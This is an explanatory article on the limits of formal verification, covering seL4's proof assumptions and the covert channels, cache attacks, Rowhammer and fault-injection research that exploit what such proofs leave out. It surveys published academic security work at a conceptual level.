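# How attackers get around formally verified systems

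## What a proof about software establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some of its inputs, a proof covers every input, so it can show that a whole class of errors is absent. Researchers began trying to verify operating systems in the 1970s, when the tools were still rudimentary. Since about 2009 they have completed such proofs for an operating-system kernel, cryptographic libraries and other software in daily use.

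An attacker can't make a valid theorem false, but can exploit what the proof leaves out or wrongly assumes. The model may omit some feature of the processor, the specification may omit something that users care about, or a condition of the proof may fail in practice. Most published cases are demonstrations or bug reports by researchers, not attacks by criminals or states.

### Specification, model and refinement

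A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that the proof shows the system to have. Researchers carry out the proof on a model, which is a mathematical description of the program, hardware and attacker. For program code, a central goal is functional correctness, which means that the program's results and state changes are those its specification allows.

The usual way to prove it is refinement, a proof that code does only what its specification allows. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, a paper on the operating-system kernel of that name, give the definition in one line. Treat the specification A and the code C as two machines that move from state to state, and write execution(A, s, e) for the set of observable states that A can reach from the starting state s through the sequence of steps e. Then C refines A if, for every s and every e,

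execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e).

The code may do only what the specification permits, but it need not use every option. For example, the specification of seL4's scheduler permits it to pick any ready thread (a strand of a program's execution) or to idle. The C code picks by priority and rotates among threads of equal priority. The specification always permits that choice, so the code refines the specification.

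Nobody can compare all the runs of the code and the specification one by one, so Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reasoned about single steps. They defined a relation between states of the code and states of the specification, and showed that whenever the relation holds and the code takes a step, the specification has a matching step after which the relation holds again. By induction, the match extends to runs of any length. They did this twice, first from an abstract specification to a detailed executable one and then from that to the C code, and chained the two results. In their model, programs running on top of the kernel may change anything they can access at any moment, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

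Every proof of this sort takes certain conditions, called proof assumptions, as given and shows that if they hold, the implementation satisfies the specification. If an assumption is false for a particular machine, the proof is still valid, but it establishes nothing about that machine.

### A PIN checker

Suppose a program checks a four-digit PIN by comparing the guess with the stored PIN one digit at a time, in order. It stops and rejects the guess at the first mismatch, and accepts the guess if all four digits match. The specification is that the program accepts a guess if and only if the guess equals the stored PIN.

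The proof is short. The program moves on to the next digit only if all the earlier ones have matched, so it accepts a guess only after four matches. A correct guess never produces a mismatch, so the program accepts it. An attacker who sees only whether each guess is accepted may have to try all 10,000 PINs.

Now suppose the attacker can time the program precisely enough to tell one comparison from two, and the PIN is 7294. The guesses 0000, 1000 and so on up to 6000 all fail at the first comparison. The guess 7000 takes slightly longer because the program goes on to check the second digit. The attacker therefore learns the first digit in at most ten guesses, and can find the second and third the same way. The last digit requires no timing, since the right value opens the lock. The search takes at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 guesses, instead of up to 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000.

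The theorem is as true as before: the program accepts only the right PIN. But the model describes the program as a function from a guess and a stored PIN to an answer, and durations do not occur in it. Had the model counted comparisons, and had the specification demanded that a rejected guess reveal nothing except the rejection, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem. Someone has to think of both additions. (A lock-out after three wrong tries would stop this attacker too, and the theorem does not cover that either.)

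This leak is a timing channel, which reveals information through how long something takes. A storage channel reveals it through a value the attacker can read. If the checker left its count of matching digits in memory that other programs could read, the same 40 guesses would be enough, and the attacker wouldn't need to measure time.

### seL4 and the hardware beneath it

These distinctions are easiest to study in the seL4 kernel, because its developers publish both the proofs and a list of what the proofs assume. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it keeps that part very small and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system, and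 that it runs in national security systems and in electric cars from the manufacturer NIO.

The original team completed the proof of seL4's functional correctness on 29 July 2009. Later proofs added integrity (no program changes data without authorisation) and confidentiality (no program learns another's data without authorisation). Each proof applies only to particular processors and configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was not complete until 2026.

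Understanding the list of assumptions requires knowing that a processor runs code at different privilege levels. Kernel code runs in privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. Applications run in user mode, where the processor blocks certain instructions and confines each program to the memory the kernel has assigned it. Control passes to the kernel when a program makes a system call or causes a fault, or when a device raises an interrupt.

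A single processor core runs many programs in turn. At a context switch, the kernel saves the current program's registers (the processor's small working store) and loads the next program's. Anything the kernel doesn't replace or clear during the switch passes to the next program.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the memory management unit translates into physical addresses using page tables that the kernel writes. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent translations. If the kernel changes a page table without flushing the old entry from the TLB, the processor may keep using the old translation.

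Caches hold copies of recently used memory close to the processor, so that a second access is faster than the first. A typical cache consists of many small sets, and each address can go into only one of them. Two programs that share no memory can still compete for the same set. When the first program's data push out the second's, the second program's next access to its data is slower, and it can measure the delay. Caches are part of the microarchitectural state, the processor contents that programs cannot read directly but that affect speed. Branch predictors, the circuits that guess which path a program will take at its next decision, are also part of this state.

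### What the seL4 proofs take as given

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. One is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm, this is about 340 lines, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct access to hardware. They matter more than their number suggests because they include the code that saves and restores registers at a context switch.

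The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. The model leaves out the caches and the TLB, on the assumption that the assembly routines manage them correctly and that they don't affect what the kernel does. Klein and colleagues relied on ordinary testing for cache and TLB management. The proof also assumes that the boot code is correct. This code is about 1,200 lines long and runs before the kernel reaches the initial state from which the proof begins.

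The seL4 proof covers the protection that virtual memory gives programs against one another. But page tables also affect how the kernel reads its own memory, and here the developers assume standard behaviour. They justify the assumption by proving a set of conditions about the kernel, though the proof checker does not ensure that the set is complete. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that readers must trust the developers on this point.

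Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor, so a misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 proof assumes that no DMA devices are present or that none misbehaves, so their drivers need to be verified separately. Some hardware can confine devices to parts of memory, but none of the builds in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* has a proof that accounts for it.

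Functional correctness and everything that rests on it depend on all six of these conditions. The seventh, information side channels, concerns only the confidentiality proof. It assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel through which information can flow, which the developers acknowledge is false. The confidentiality theorem therefore holds only for the channels in the model. It covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

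Confidentiality has further conditions because functional correctness does not imply it. The scheduler's specification, for example, permits any choice among ready threads. Code that chose a thread based on a secret would satisfy that specification and still leak the secret to anyone who could see which thread ran. Murray and colleagues had to rid the specification of every open choice that programs could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

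The seL4 information-flow proof also assumes that the system is configured in a particular way. The system must be divided correctly into partitions, the compartments between which information may flow only as a stated policy allows. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to poll their devices. Each capability (an unforgeable token that grants access to an object) that crosses a partition boundary needs a spare copy that no one can access. Without that copy, a partition could send a signal by letting an object's last capability disappear, which causes seL4 to destroy the object.

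The seven assumptions leave out two familiar concerns, the C compiler and the logic and software behind the proof. The first version of the proof assumed the compiler was correct, but for some builds a separate set of tools now proves that the compiled binary matches the C code. The proof still depends on higher-order logic being consistent and on Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proof, being sound. The developers list these two assumptions separately and consider a failure of either very unlikely.

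The verification boundary separates code that the proofs cover from code that people trust without proof. In seL4, this boundary runs through the kernel itself, because the proofs don't cover its boot code or assembly. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including tools and hardware.

### Deductive proofs and empirical claims

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of assumption. Environmental assumptions are conditions that whoever deploys the system can control, such as whether interrupts are switched off. Attack-model expectations concern what the adversary can do. Domain hypotheses are supposed facts about the world that nobody in the project controls. One example is that hardware performs to its specification, which attacks that flip bits in memory have shown to be false of many machines. The paper keeps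 attack-model expectations separate because they create a moral hazard, since one can always get a proof to work by assuming a weaker attacker.

seL4's list has all three. Whether a DMA device is present is a matter of deployment, and the correct working of the processor is a domain hypothesis. The side-channel entry, like the missing clock in the PIN example, is an expectation about the attacker. Assembly and boot code fit the scheme less well. They are part of the program, and the developers could in principle bring them inside the proof; they did once verify the design of an earlier version of the boot code.

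More broadly, Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive proofs from empirical claims about security. A proof derives a statement about a model from axioms and rules, while the claim that a deployed system is secure rests on observation. Even a sound proof, which no observation can refute, therefore cannot by itself establish that a deployed system is secure.

One example is a fragment of C that reads an array element only after checking that the index lies within the array. One could model the data cache and prove that this code alters only the cache sets that its own variables can occupy. Before January 2018, an engineer might reasonably have believed that this result also held on real processors. Then researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits speculative execution. A modern processor guesses the outcome of the check and runs ahead, so it may fetch memory from beyond the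 end of the array. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the cache has already changed. The theorem is still true of the model, but the belief that it held on real processors was false.

Readers often miss the difference between what a proof establishes and what it assumes. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Experts have some trouble too. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that it took about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

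### The case for proof

The proof is still valuable despite these limits. Klein, who helped build it, makes the best argument for its value in *Correct OS kernel?*, written when the first proof was new. He grants that functional correctness is not yet security, which would need its own definition. But if the assumptions hold, many standard attacks on a kernel become impossible. The kernel can have no buffer overflows (writes past the end of a memory area), no injected foreign code and no use of null pointers. These were real risks before verification. Testing and months of student use had turned up 16 bugs, and verification then found another 144 in the C code, many of them serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

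Klein concludes that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", which was all of the kernel's C code at the time except the boot code. An evaluator can skip those lines and examine what is left. The same applies to an attacker: "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." Murray and van Oorschot quote earlier work that makes a similar point, that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. They add that other methods depend on conditions too. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, gives assurance only if the program in use never enters a state that the fuzzer did not visit, and for any program of real size that condition almost certainly fails.

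The record since 2009 fits Klein's account. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years, and small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The developers counted these defects themselves, but they have published their failures as well as their success, and outsiders have been able to inspect the code and proofs since 2014.

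Klein's argument is weaker in supposing that the remaining doubt sits in a few places that one can find. The seL4 Foundation describes its assumptions as an exhaustive list of small, specific pieces, but some assumptions are implicit in the model and appear on no list. Murray and van Oorschot examined a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on an Arm processor stay isolated from one another. The proof relies on a formal description of the processor about 7,000 lines long. Arm's manual leaves certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from one moment to the next, but the formal description treats them as always the same constant. One could therefore prove that an instruction yields the same unknown value every time, which the manual gives no reason to expect of a real chip. Murray and van Oorschot think the discrepancy is probably harmless for the isolation property, but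 they had to read the definitions closely to find it and consider its effect on that specific property to judge it.

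## Hidden processor state and induced hardware faults

A kernel proof relies on a hardware model that includes only part of a real processor's state. Programs can sometimes set and read the rest, and physical disturbances can change memory or instructions in ways that the model rules out. Either can break a proved property on a real machine. The cases in this section are all researchers' demonstrations or developers' bug reports.

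### State that the kernel never reads

In November 2012, seL4's developers completed the confidentiality proof. As part of this, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had to show that the processor's registers carry nothing over when the kernel switches from one partition to the next. They had to show the same for the globals frame, a page of memory that all threads share on Arm and that the kernel rewrites for each thread it runs.

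They warned that the proof might still hold despite "an obvious covert storage channel" if someone moved the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them at a partition switch. The proof exposes any choice that the specification leaves open and programs can observe, but a register that the kernel never reads affects none of the kernel's choices.

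Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons, a developer of seL4, found a channel of this kind. Murray and van Oorschot report that it was already present on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified the kernel.

The channel used the exclusive monitor, a small piece of processor state that helps programs update shared memory safely. A load-exclusive instruction reads a word of memory and sets the monitor. A later store-exclusive instruction writes only if the monitor is still set, and reports whether it succeeded. seL4 did not clear the monitor at a context switch, so one thread could send one bit to the next by setting the monitor or leaving it clear. The next thread could read that bit by attempting a store-exclusive and checking whether it succeeded.

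That could carry one bit per switch between threads that the kernel was supposed to isolate. The receiver reads a value and needs no clock, so this is a storage channel, the kind of channel the theorem was meant to exclude. Murray and van Oorschot say that threads could "conceivably" signal this way, but they describe no working exploit.

Clearing the monitor closes this channel, but there might have been others like it. Within months the developers began using proof to look for them. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen had already written a formal model of Arm's ARMv7 instruction set and tested it extensively against real processors. The seL4 team proved integrity and confidentiality properties over that model. If an instruction could read or write state that the team had forgotten, a proof of confidentiality should fail at that instruction. The team later connected these proofs to the kernel's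 own model, though as of 2018 it had not published them. Murray and van Oorschot concede that a careful reader might have found any forgotten state by hand, but think the proof gave more confidence that none remained.

This search could find only state that the instruction-set model contains. The model includes only what Arm's manual defines for programs (registers, memory and a few extras such as the exclusive monitor) and has no caches.

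### Two values in one memory cell

*Cache Storage Channels* (Guanciale, Nemati and colleagues, 2016) showed that caches on Arm processors can affect which value a program reads as well as how fast it runs, so a formal model that leaves out the caches can miss more than timing differences.

Two virtual addresses can refer to the same physical memory cell, and the page tables can mark one as cached and the other as uncached. Reading through the cached address puts a copy of the cell in the cache. Writing through the uncached address then changes the memory but not the copy, so a program that reads through the cached address gets the old value until other data push the copy out. After that, the same address yields the new value, although nobody has written to the cell between the two reads. This cannot happen in a model without caches, where every cell has exactly one value.

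The effect defeats any program that checks a value and uses it later. Guanciale and colleagues demonstrated this on an ARMv7 hypervisor, a program that runs several guest operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. Researchers had verified the hypervisor against a model without caches. Its guests prepare their own page tables, and the hypervisor checks each table before the processor may use it. A malicious guest can arrange for the cache to hold a harmless table while memory holds a dangerous one. The hypervisor reads and approves the harmless copy. After that copy leaves the cache, the processor uses the dangerous table, which can give the guest access to memory outside its own even though the hypervisor's code runs exactly as verified.

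The other two attacks extracted secrets. The attacker prepares memory cells of its own with two values each and lets the victim run. If the victim's memory accesses pushed a cell's copy out of the cache, the attacker reads the new value from that cell; otherwise it reads the old one. The attacker can then tell which parts of the cache the victim used. Attackers had long obtained the same information by measuring delays, but those measurements are noisy, and a system can try to withhold accurate clocks. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small single-board computer, Guanciale and colleagues recovered a 128-bit key for AES, the standard encryption cipher, from a service running in TrustZone, Arm's protected environment for sensitive code. The third attack used the instruction cache to recover the secret exponent from a modular exponentiation, the central calculation in RSA encryption.

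One repair is for the hypervisor to evict cached copies of a page table before checking it. Another is to require that page tables stay in memory that guests can access only through the cache. Guanciale and colleagues added caches to the hardware model and gave a method for proving from the trusted program's binary code that such a defence works. The new proof is harder because it must show that cache and memory agree wherever the old proof treated them as one.

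seL4's model also leaves out the caches. The page-table attack does not carry over directly, because the seL4 kernel writes page tables itself and does not approve tables that a guest has prepared. But its developers still take it on trust that the kernel manages the caches correctly, and in 2026 part of that assumption turned out to be false.

### Two defects in verified configurations of seL4

The release notes for seL4 16.0.0, dated 22 July 2026, describe a release focused on validating assumptions and on checks in unverified code. Two of the security defects it fixes also affected verified Arm configurations.

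The first was in cache maintenance, the operations by which a program asks the kernel to clean or discard cached data. A program could hold an out-of-date capability that still described a memory frame as mapped after the mapping had gone. If the program requested cache maintenance with that capability, the kernel passed the unmapped address to the processor without checking it. The processor then raised a fault inside the kernel, which crashed the whole system. The defect, which the developers rate as critical, affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm with the hypervisor extensions off.

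The proof assumed that cache-maintenance operations behave correctly, so it did not require the address to be mapped. Only a program with the authority to map and unmap memory could trigger the crash. seL4's two frameworks for building systems, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components that authority, but a component that manages raw memory for itself could acquire it.

The second defect closely resembles the exclusive monitor defect. When seL4 runs as a hypervisor, guest operating systems run at a middle privilege level that Arm calls EL1, above applications and below the kernel. When a guest has the processor translate an address, the register PAR_EL1 holds the result. seL4 failed to save and restore this register properly at a context switch. If the kernel switched to another guest before the first had read its result, the second could overwrite that result, and the first would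 then read a wrong value. The false assumption was that the context-switching code handles every register that matters. The defect was in all earlier versions on 32-bit Arm and in versions since 9.0.0 on 64-bit Arm.

The developers rate the PAR_EL1 defect as medium severity because an attacker needs precise timing and gains only limited influence over one register. Ordinary applications cannot access that register, so the earlier search for hidden state, which concerned what user-level programs can see, would probably have missed the defect.

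These defects are consistent with the record that the seL4 Foundation reports. Both are in areas that the proof does not cover, according to its published assumptions: cache management and context switching. The developers had named both areas for well over a decade before anyone fixed these two mistakes, so a published assumption can stay wrong for a long time.

### Rowhammer

A developer can correct a missing register save in software, but it is much harder to compensate for memory that does not keep its contents. Nearly every proof about software assumes, usually implicitly, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot give Rowhammer as their main example of an attack that violates this assumption.

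Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program reads the same row often enough in a short time, the disturbance accumulates and some bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program needs no permission to access those rows, because it uses only ordinary reads of its own memory, which any kernel must allow.

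A refinement proof shows that each step of the code keeps its state matched to the specification's. A flipped bit changes the state even though neither the kernel nor a user program has taken a step. The states may then no longer match, so the theorem does not cover what the kernel does from that point on. seL4's model assumes that hostile programs can change only memory they have access to, but a Rowhammer attack can flip bits in other memory.

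Page tables are an obvious target because each entry contains the number of a physical page, and one flipped bit in that number redirects a program to a different page. If that page contains page tables, the program can rewrite them and reach all of memory. The kernel's proof of isolation depends on the page tables holding what the kernel wrote.

Memory manufacturers have tried to restore the assumption with hardware defences, and *Thunderhammer* (2025) traces how researchers got past them. On DDR3, an older generation of memory, hammering one or two rows was enough to flip bits. DDR4 added Target Row Refresh, which detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before bits can flip. It can track only a few rows at a time, so the TRRespass attack hammered many at once. A later attack, Blacksmith, caused further flips by accessing rows in irregular patterns.

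DDR5, the current generation, resisted attack for longer. According to the background section of *TFL* (2026), a paper on corrupting language models through bit flips, the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses found that its cells were no sturdier than those of earlier generations. DDR5 was harder to attack because it refreshes its rows more often and contains undocumented defences, which leave an attacker less time to hammer. Another attack, Phoenix, then overcame these protections and produced flips reliably.

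*ρHammer* (2025) did something similar for recent Intel processors. The earlier methods it tested for comparison produced no flips on two generations, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake. Using prefetch instructions, which ask the processor to fetch data in advance, ρHammer found 892 flips in 38 seconds on Alder Lake, 61 of them exploitable, and 846 flips in 35 seconds on Raptor Lake, 43 of them exploitable. The researchers then carried out complete attacks that corrupted page-table entries on both generations.

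Rowhammer attacks no longer have to come from the main processor. *Thunderhammer* produced bit flips through PCIe, the internal connection for expansion cards, and through Thunderbolt, which uses an external USB-C port. *HammerSim* (2026), which simulates Rowhammer, cites GDDRHammer, a 2026 attack that starts from a graphics processor and crosses into other components. These attacks bear on seL4's assumption about DMA devices because hammering corrupts data in rows that the device never addresses, so confining a device to certain addresses may not be enough.

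None of these demonstrations targeted a verified kernel, but the attacks depend on the memory modules and the processor, which a proof about the kernel's code doesn't change. Similarly, a proof that cryptographic code computes the right result doesn't cover a run in which a hardware fault changes its data. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) cites two works that used Rowhammer to recover secret keys. One attacked FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other attacked the signing keys of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

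One could replace the assumption that bits in memory never flip with an estimate of how often they do. The title of the QRD paper describes such a framework, for estimating the probability that disturbed memory makes a system fail. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that probabilistic guarantees will work, because there is little data to check the numbers against. An attacker also makes the estimate harder, because accidental flips are rare and deliberate hammering concentrates them where they do the most damage.

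### A proven countermeasure under electromagnetic pulses

An attacker with physical access to the device can also make its processor misread or skip an instruction by briefly disturbing the supply voltage or clock, or by using a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. Researchers have studied such fault attacks since 1997, mainly on smart cards and other small devices that hold secrets. seL4's published assumptions exclude these attacks.

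Other researchers included faults in the model, and one group tested its proof against real hardware. In *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014), Moro, Heydemann and colleagues proposed a way to make a program work correctly even if the processor skips any single instruction. They worked with Thumb-2, a set of 151 instructions that many small Arm processors use. The simplest instructions have the same effect whether the processor executes them once or twice, so writing each of them twice is enough.

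Others need more care. An instruction that adds register r3 to register r1 and stores the sum in r1 would give the wrong answer if it ran twice. The replacement first copies r1 to a spare register x:

x ← r1
x ← r1
r1 ← x + r3
r1 ← x + r3

If the processor skips any one of the four lines, r1 still ends up with the right sum.

To prove this, Moro and colleagues described the original instruction and its replacement as two machines that move from state to state. They gave the second machine an extra kind of step, a skip, which changes only the position in the program, and allowed at most one skip per run. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of such a machine, then confirmed that both machines always finish with the same values in every register that the program still needs. To keep this feasible, they usually modelled 4-bit registers instead of the real 32-bit ones, though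 larger registers gave the same results. They assumed that memory stays intact, and they treated each replacement separately, since a correct result from one instruction is a correct start for the next.

Not every instruction has a safe replacement. Some that communicate with other hardware have none, and some that both read and set the processor's status flags have one only if the program doesn't use the flags afterwards. The cost is also high:

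| Program | Clock cycles | Code size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 9,595 → 20,503 (+113.7%) | 490 → 1,480 (+202%) |
| AES, MiBench version | 9,294 → 26,618 (+186.4%) | 3,372 → 9,776 (+189.9%) |
| SHA-0 hash, MiBench version | 4,738 → 10,558 (+122.8%) | 746 → 2,076 (+178.2%) |
| AES, last two rounds only | 9,595 → 11,374 (+18.6%) | 490 → 1,874 (+282.5%) |

Protecting only the last two rounds of AES avoids most of the slowdown but makes the program even larger than protecting every round does, presumably because it then needs both protected and unprotected copies of the same code.

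The group tested the method in *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (2014). They held a small coil over an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller and fired 10-nanosecond pulses at up to 210 volts, varying their timing in steps of 0.2 nanoseconds. The first target was a single subroutine call, and the proven replacement for it did not seem to help in its default form.

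The attack worked because the chip fetches its program 32 bits at a time, and many Thumb-2 instructions are only 16 bits long, so an instruction and its duplicate can arrive together. One pulse could then ruin both. The proof allowed for only one fault, but a pulse that ruined both copies counted as two faults in the model. When the researchers forced every instruction into a 32-bit form, so that duplicates arrived separately, the countermeasure became very effective.

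They next protected a longer piece of code from FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. This code starts the first task, and one of its instructions takes the processor out of privileged mode. If a fault removes that instruction, the task can keep full control of the hardware. Even with 32-bit instructions, the protection worked well only against pulses of positive voltage.

The researchers attribute the result to a fault model that was too simple. *Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014) had reported, from experiments on a 32-bit microcontroller, that a pulse corrupts instructions and data as they travel from the chip's Flash memory, so an attacker can alter loaded data or turn one instruction into another. Skipping an instruction is only a special case of such a replacement. Moro and colleagues knew this when they wrote the proof. They chose the simpler model because nobody had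 published a practical attack that relied on controlling the replacement precisely, and because two separate faults a few cycles apart would have needed much more expensive equipment. Both reasons concern what attackers find convenient, and in the experiment uncontrolled corruption was enough to cause problems.

The same experiments tested a second countermeasure, designed by Barenghi and colleagues, which had no such proof. It detects faults by executing an instruction twice into different registers and comparing the results. It covers fewer instructions than the first countermeasure but a wider range of faults. Applied to every instruction in another piece of FreeRTOS code, in 32-bit form, it left fewer than 20 faulty outputs at each voltage tested. This isn't a fair comparison, because the code contained only instructions that the second method can handle. The result still suggests that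 a realistic fault model can matter more than a proof based on a narrow one.

### Proofs with other fault models

Later work moved the fault model closer to the hardware or applied it to whole programs. *From low-level fault modeling (of a pipeline attack) to a proven hardening* takes the first approach, arguing that instruction-level models omit details of the processor's internals and so give weaker guarantees. Including those details makes a countermeasure harder to reason about. The paper shows that such reasoning is possible for one attack on the pipeline, the part of a processor that works on several instructions at once, and presents a hardening scheme with a proof.

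Compilers offer a way to protect larger programs. In *Formally verified software countermeasures for control-flow integrity of smart card C code*, Heydemann, Lalande and Berthomé (2019) added checks to C programs to detect faults that divert execution from its intended path. On three encryption algorithms, the checks increased running time by 41% to 138% on an x86 processor and by 45% to 217% on ARMv7. To limit the slowdown, Heydemann et al. first search a program for weak regions and then protect only those.

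In *Formally verified hardening of C programs against hardware fault injection*, Pesin, Boulmé and colleagues (2025) built such checks into CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave as their source code does. They proved that the checks don't change what a program does when no fault occurs. They also extended the formal meaning of CompCert's intermediate language to include faults, and proved that every attack in that model either triggers a check or has no observable effect.

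One of their test programs is a PIN checker. Even if its code is functionally correct, an attacker who makes the processor take the wrong branch after the comparison can have any PIN accepted. The new theorem covers this type of fault, but not all the protections in the compiler. Chamois-CompCert's documentation, *The CompCert verified compiler* (2024), lists proofs of robustness for the two control-flow checks. For a third protection, which loads data twice to catch corrupted memory reads, it lists only the proof that normal behaviour stays the same.

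An optimising compiler may also delete redundant checks, because a check that can fail only after a hardware fault is unnecessary if the hardware works correctly. Pesin and colleagues therefore insert special copy instructions that the optimiser must leave unchanged. Their fault model applies to the compiler's intermediate language, some stages before the machine code. The objection to instruction-level models applies more strongly here, since a fault in the machine code might have effects that no fault in the intermediate language has.

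Chip designers face the same problem when they build redundancy into circuits. *SYNFI* (2022) analyses chip designs for weaknesses to faults before they are manufactured. The paper applies this analysis to OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that runs two copies of its processor core, the second slightly delayed, and raises an alarm if their outputs differ. The analysis confirmed that the design software had not removed the second core's comparison logic as redundant. It then started with a bit already flipped by an attacker in an instruction address from the main core, and searched for further faults that would prevent the alarm. It found that a single additional fault, in the circuit that reports the mismatch, could prevent it.

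Two well-placed faults are harder to achieve than one, and in 2014 Moro and colleagues did not consider two faults within a few clock cycles to be a realistic threat. In 2023, Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues wrote that current applications require protection against several faults at different times or places in one run. They called this a cat-and-mouse game, partly because each countermeasure adds code that an attacker can target.

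## Timing channels between programs isolated by seL4

seL4's developers have always acknowledged that their proofs leave out timing channels, whereas forgotten registers and flipped bits break conditions that they believed to hold. Even on a fault-free machine running a bug-free kernel, two programs that share no memory can communicate by slowing each other down. The attacks below are laboratory demonstrations, and most use programs that researchers wrote for the purpose.

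### What the information-flow theorem proves

seL4's confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that what one program does has no effect on what another can observe. Take two partitions: High, which holds a secret, and Low, which must not learn it. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain the property by comparing two runs of the system that start from the same state except for High's secret. If Low cannot tell the runs apart, no information has flowed from High to Low.

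In symbols, write s ≈ t when the states s and t look the same to Low. Leaving aside some side conditions, the proof shows that

if s ≈ t, and one step leads from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′.

By induction, Low sees the same thing throughout both runs.

The theorem represents time only as logical time, counted in timer ticks. The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, with turns of fixed length, so High cannot signal to Low by ending its turn early or holding on to the processor. But steps in the model have no duration, so its states do not include the number of memory reads that Low completes between two ticks. Adding durations would require an exact description of caches and branch predictors. The instruction set, the published specification of the interface between hardware and software, deliberately omits these details so that manufacturers can make chips faster without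 breaking programs.

Even storage channels can be hard for proofs to cover. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm needed new techniques because the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units may stay in physical registers after a context switch.

### How a sender signals through the cache

Researchers who study timing usually call a partition a security domain, or just a domain. Suppose one domain contains a sender, which has access to a secret, and another contains a receiver. The sender might be an untrusted application that handles private data and that the system is supposed to confine. It need not be malicious, since speculative execution can turn fragments of benign code into a sender.

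In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) studied the timing channel between two programs that use separate memory and take turns on one processor core under seL4. One of their chips, Samsung's Exynos4412, has a 1 MiB second-level cache made up of 32,768 lines of 32 bytes each.

The receiver first reads one word from each of enough memory blocks to fill the cache with its own data. Then the sender runs and touches some number of blocks in its own memory. Each of these enters the cache and pushes out one of the receiver's blocks. When the receiver runs again and rereads its data, the blocks still in the cache arrive quickly, and the others have to come from main memory. The more blocks the sender touched, the fewer the receiver can read in a turn. When the sender pushed out 8,000 blocks, for instance, the receiver read about 20,000. The sender's message is the number of blocks it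 touches, which the receiver can roughly work out by counting how many of its own blocks it read.

To use a timing channel, a receiver needs two clocks, and the sender must be able to change how fast one runs relative to the other. One clock is the receiver's own progress, which no system can hide from it. Cock and colleagues used the end of each turn on the processor as the second. seL4's scheduler ends turns at regular intervals, which gives even a program that cannot read the time an accurate clock. The channel works without the kernel breaking its specification or letting the receiver read anything that belongs to the sender.

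### Measurements on six processors

Cock and colleagues collected about 2,000 hours of observations over a year, covering this channel and a remote timing attack on the encryption library OpenSSL. For each message that could be sent through the cache, they recorded how often the receiver made each possible observation. They used these frequencies to calculate the channel's capacity, which is the most information an observation can carry on average. The capacity on the Exynos4412 was about 7 bits. Each observation took three one-millisecond turns, so the receiver could make about 333 observations per second, and the channel could carry roughly 2,300 bits per second.

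Instruction-based scheduling is one of two defences tried against the cache channel. It ends a program's turn after a fixed number of instructions, so the receiver can no longer learn anything about real time from when the turn ends. It works only if the receiver has no other clock, which rules out most systems with a network connection.

The other defence, cache colouring, keeps the two programs in separate parts of the cache. On the Exynos4412, 11 bits of a physical address determine a block's cache set. Four of those bits also belong to the page number, which the operating system chooses when it allocates memory. Pages that differ in any of these four bits never share a cache set, so memory divides into 2⁴ = 16 "colours". In general, a cache of size S with w lines per set and pages of size P has S/(wP) colours, here 1 MiB/(16 × 4 KiB) = 16. Giving each program its own colours divides the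 cache between them.

Colouring does not work for the first-level (L1) caches inside the core, because they are too small to have more than one colour or because the processor selects their sets by virtual address, which the operating system doesn't control. The kernel therefore flushes (empties) them when it switches domains.

| Chip (year of release) | No defence (bits/s) | Instruction-based scheduling (bits/s) | Cache colouring (bits/s) |
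|---|---|---|---|
| i.MX31, Arm (2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550, Intel (2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730, Arm (2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358, Arm (2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
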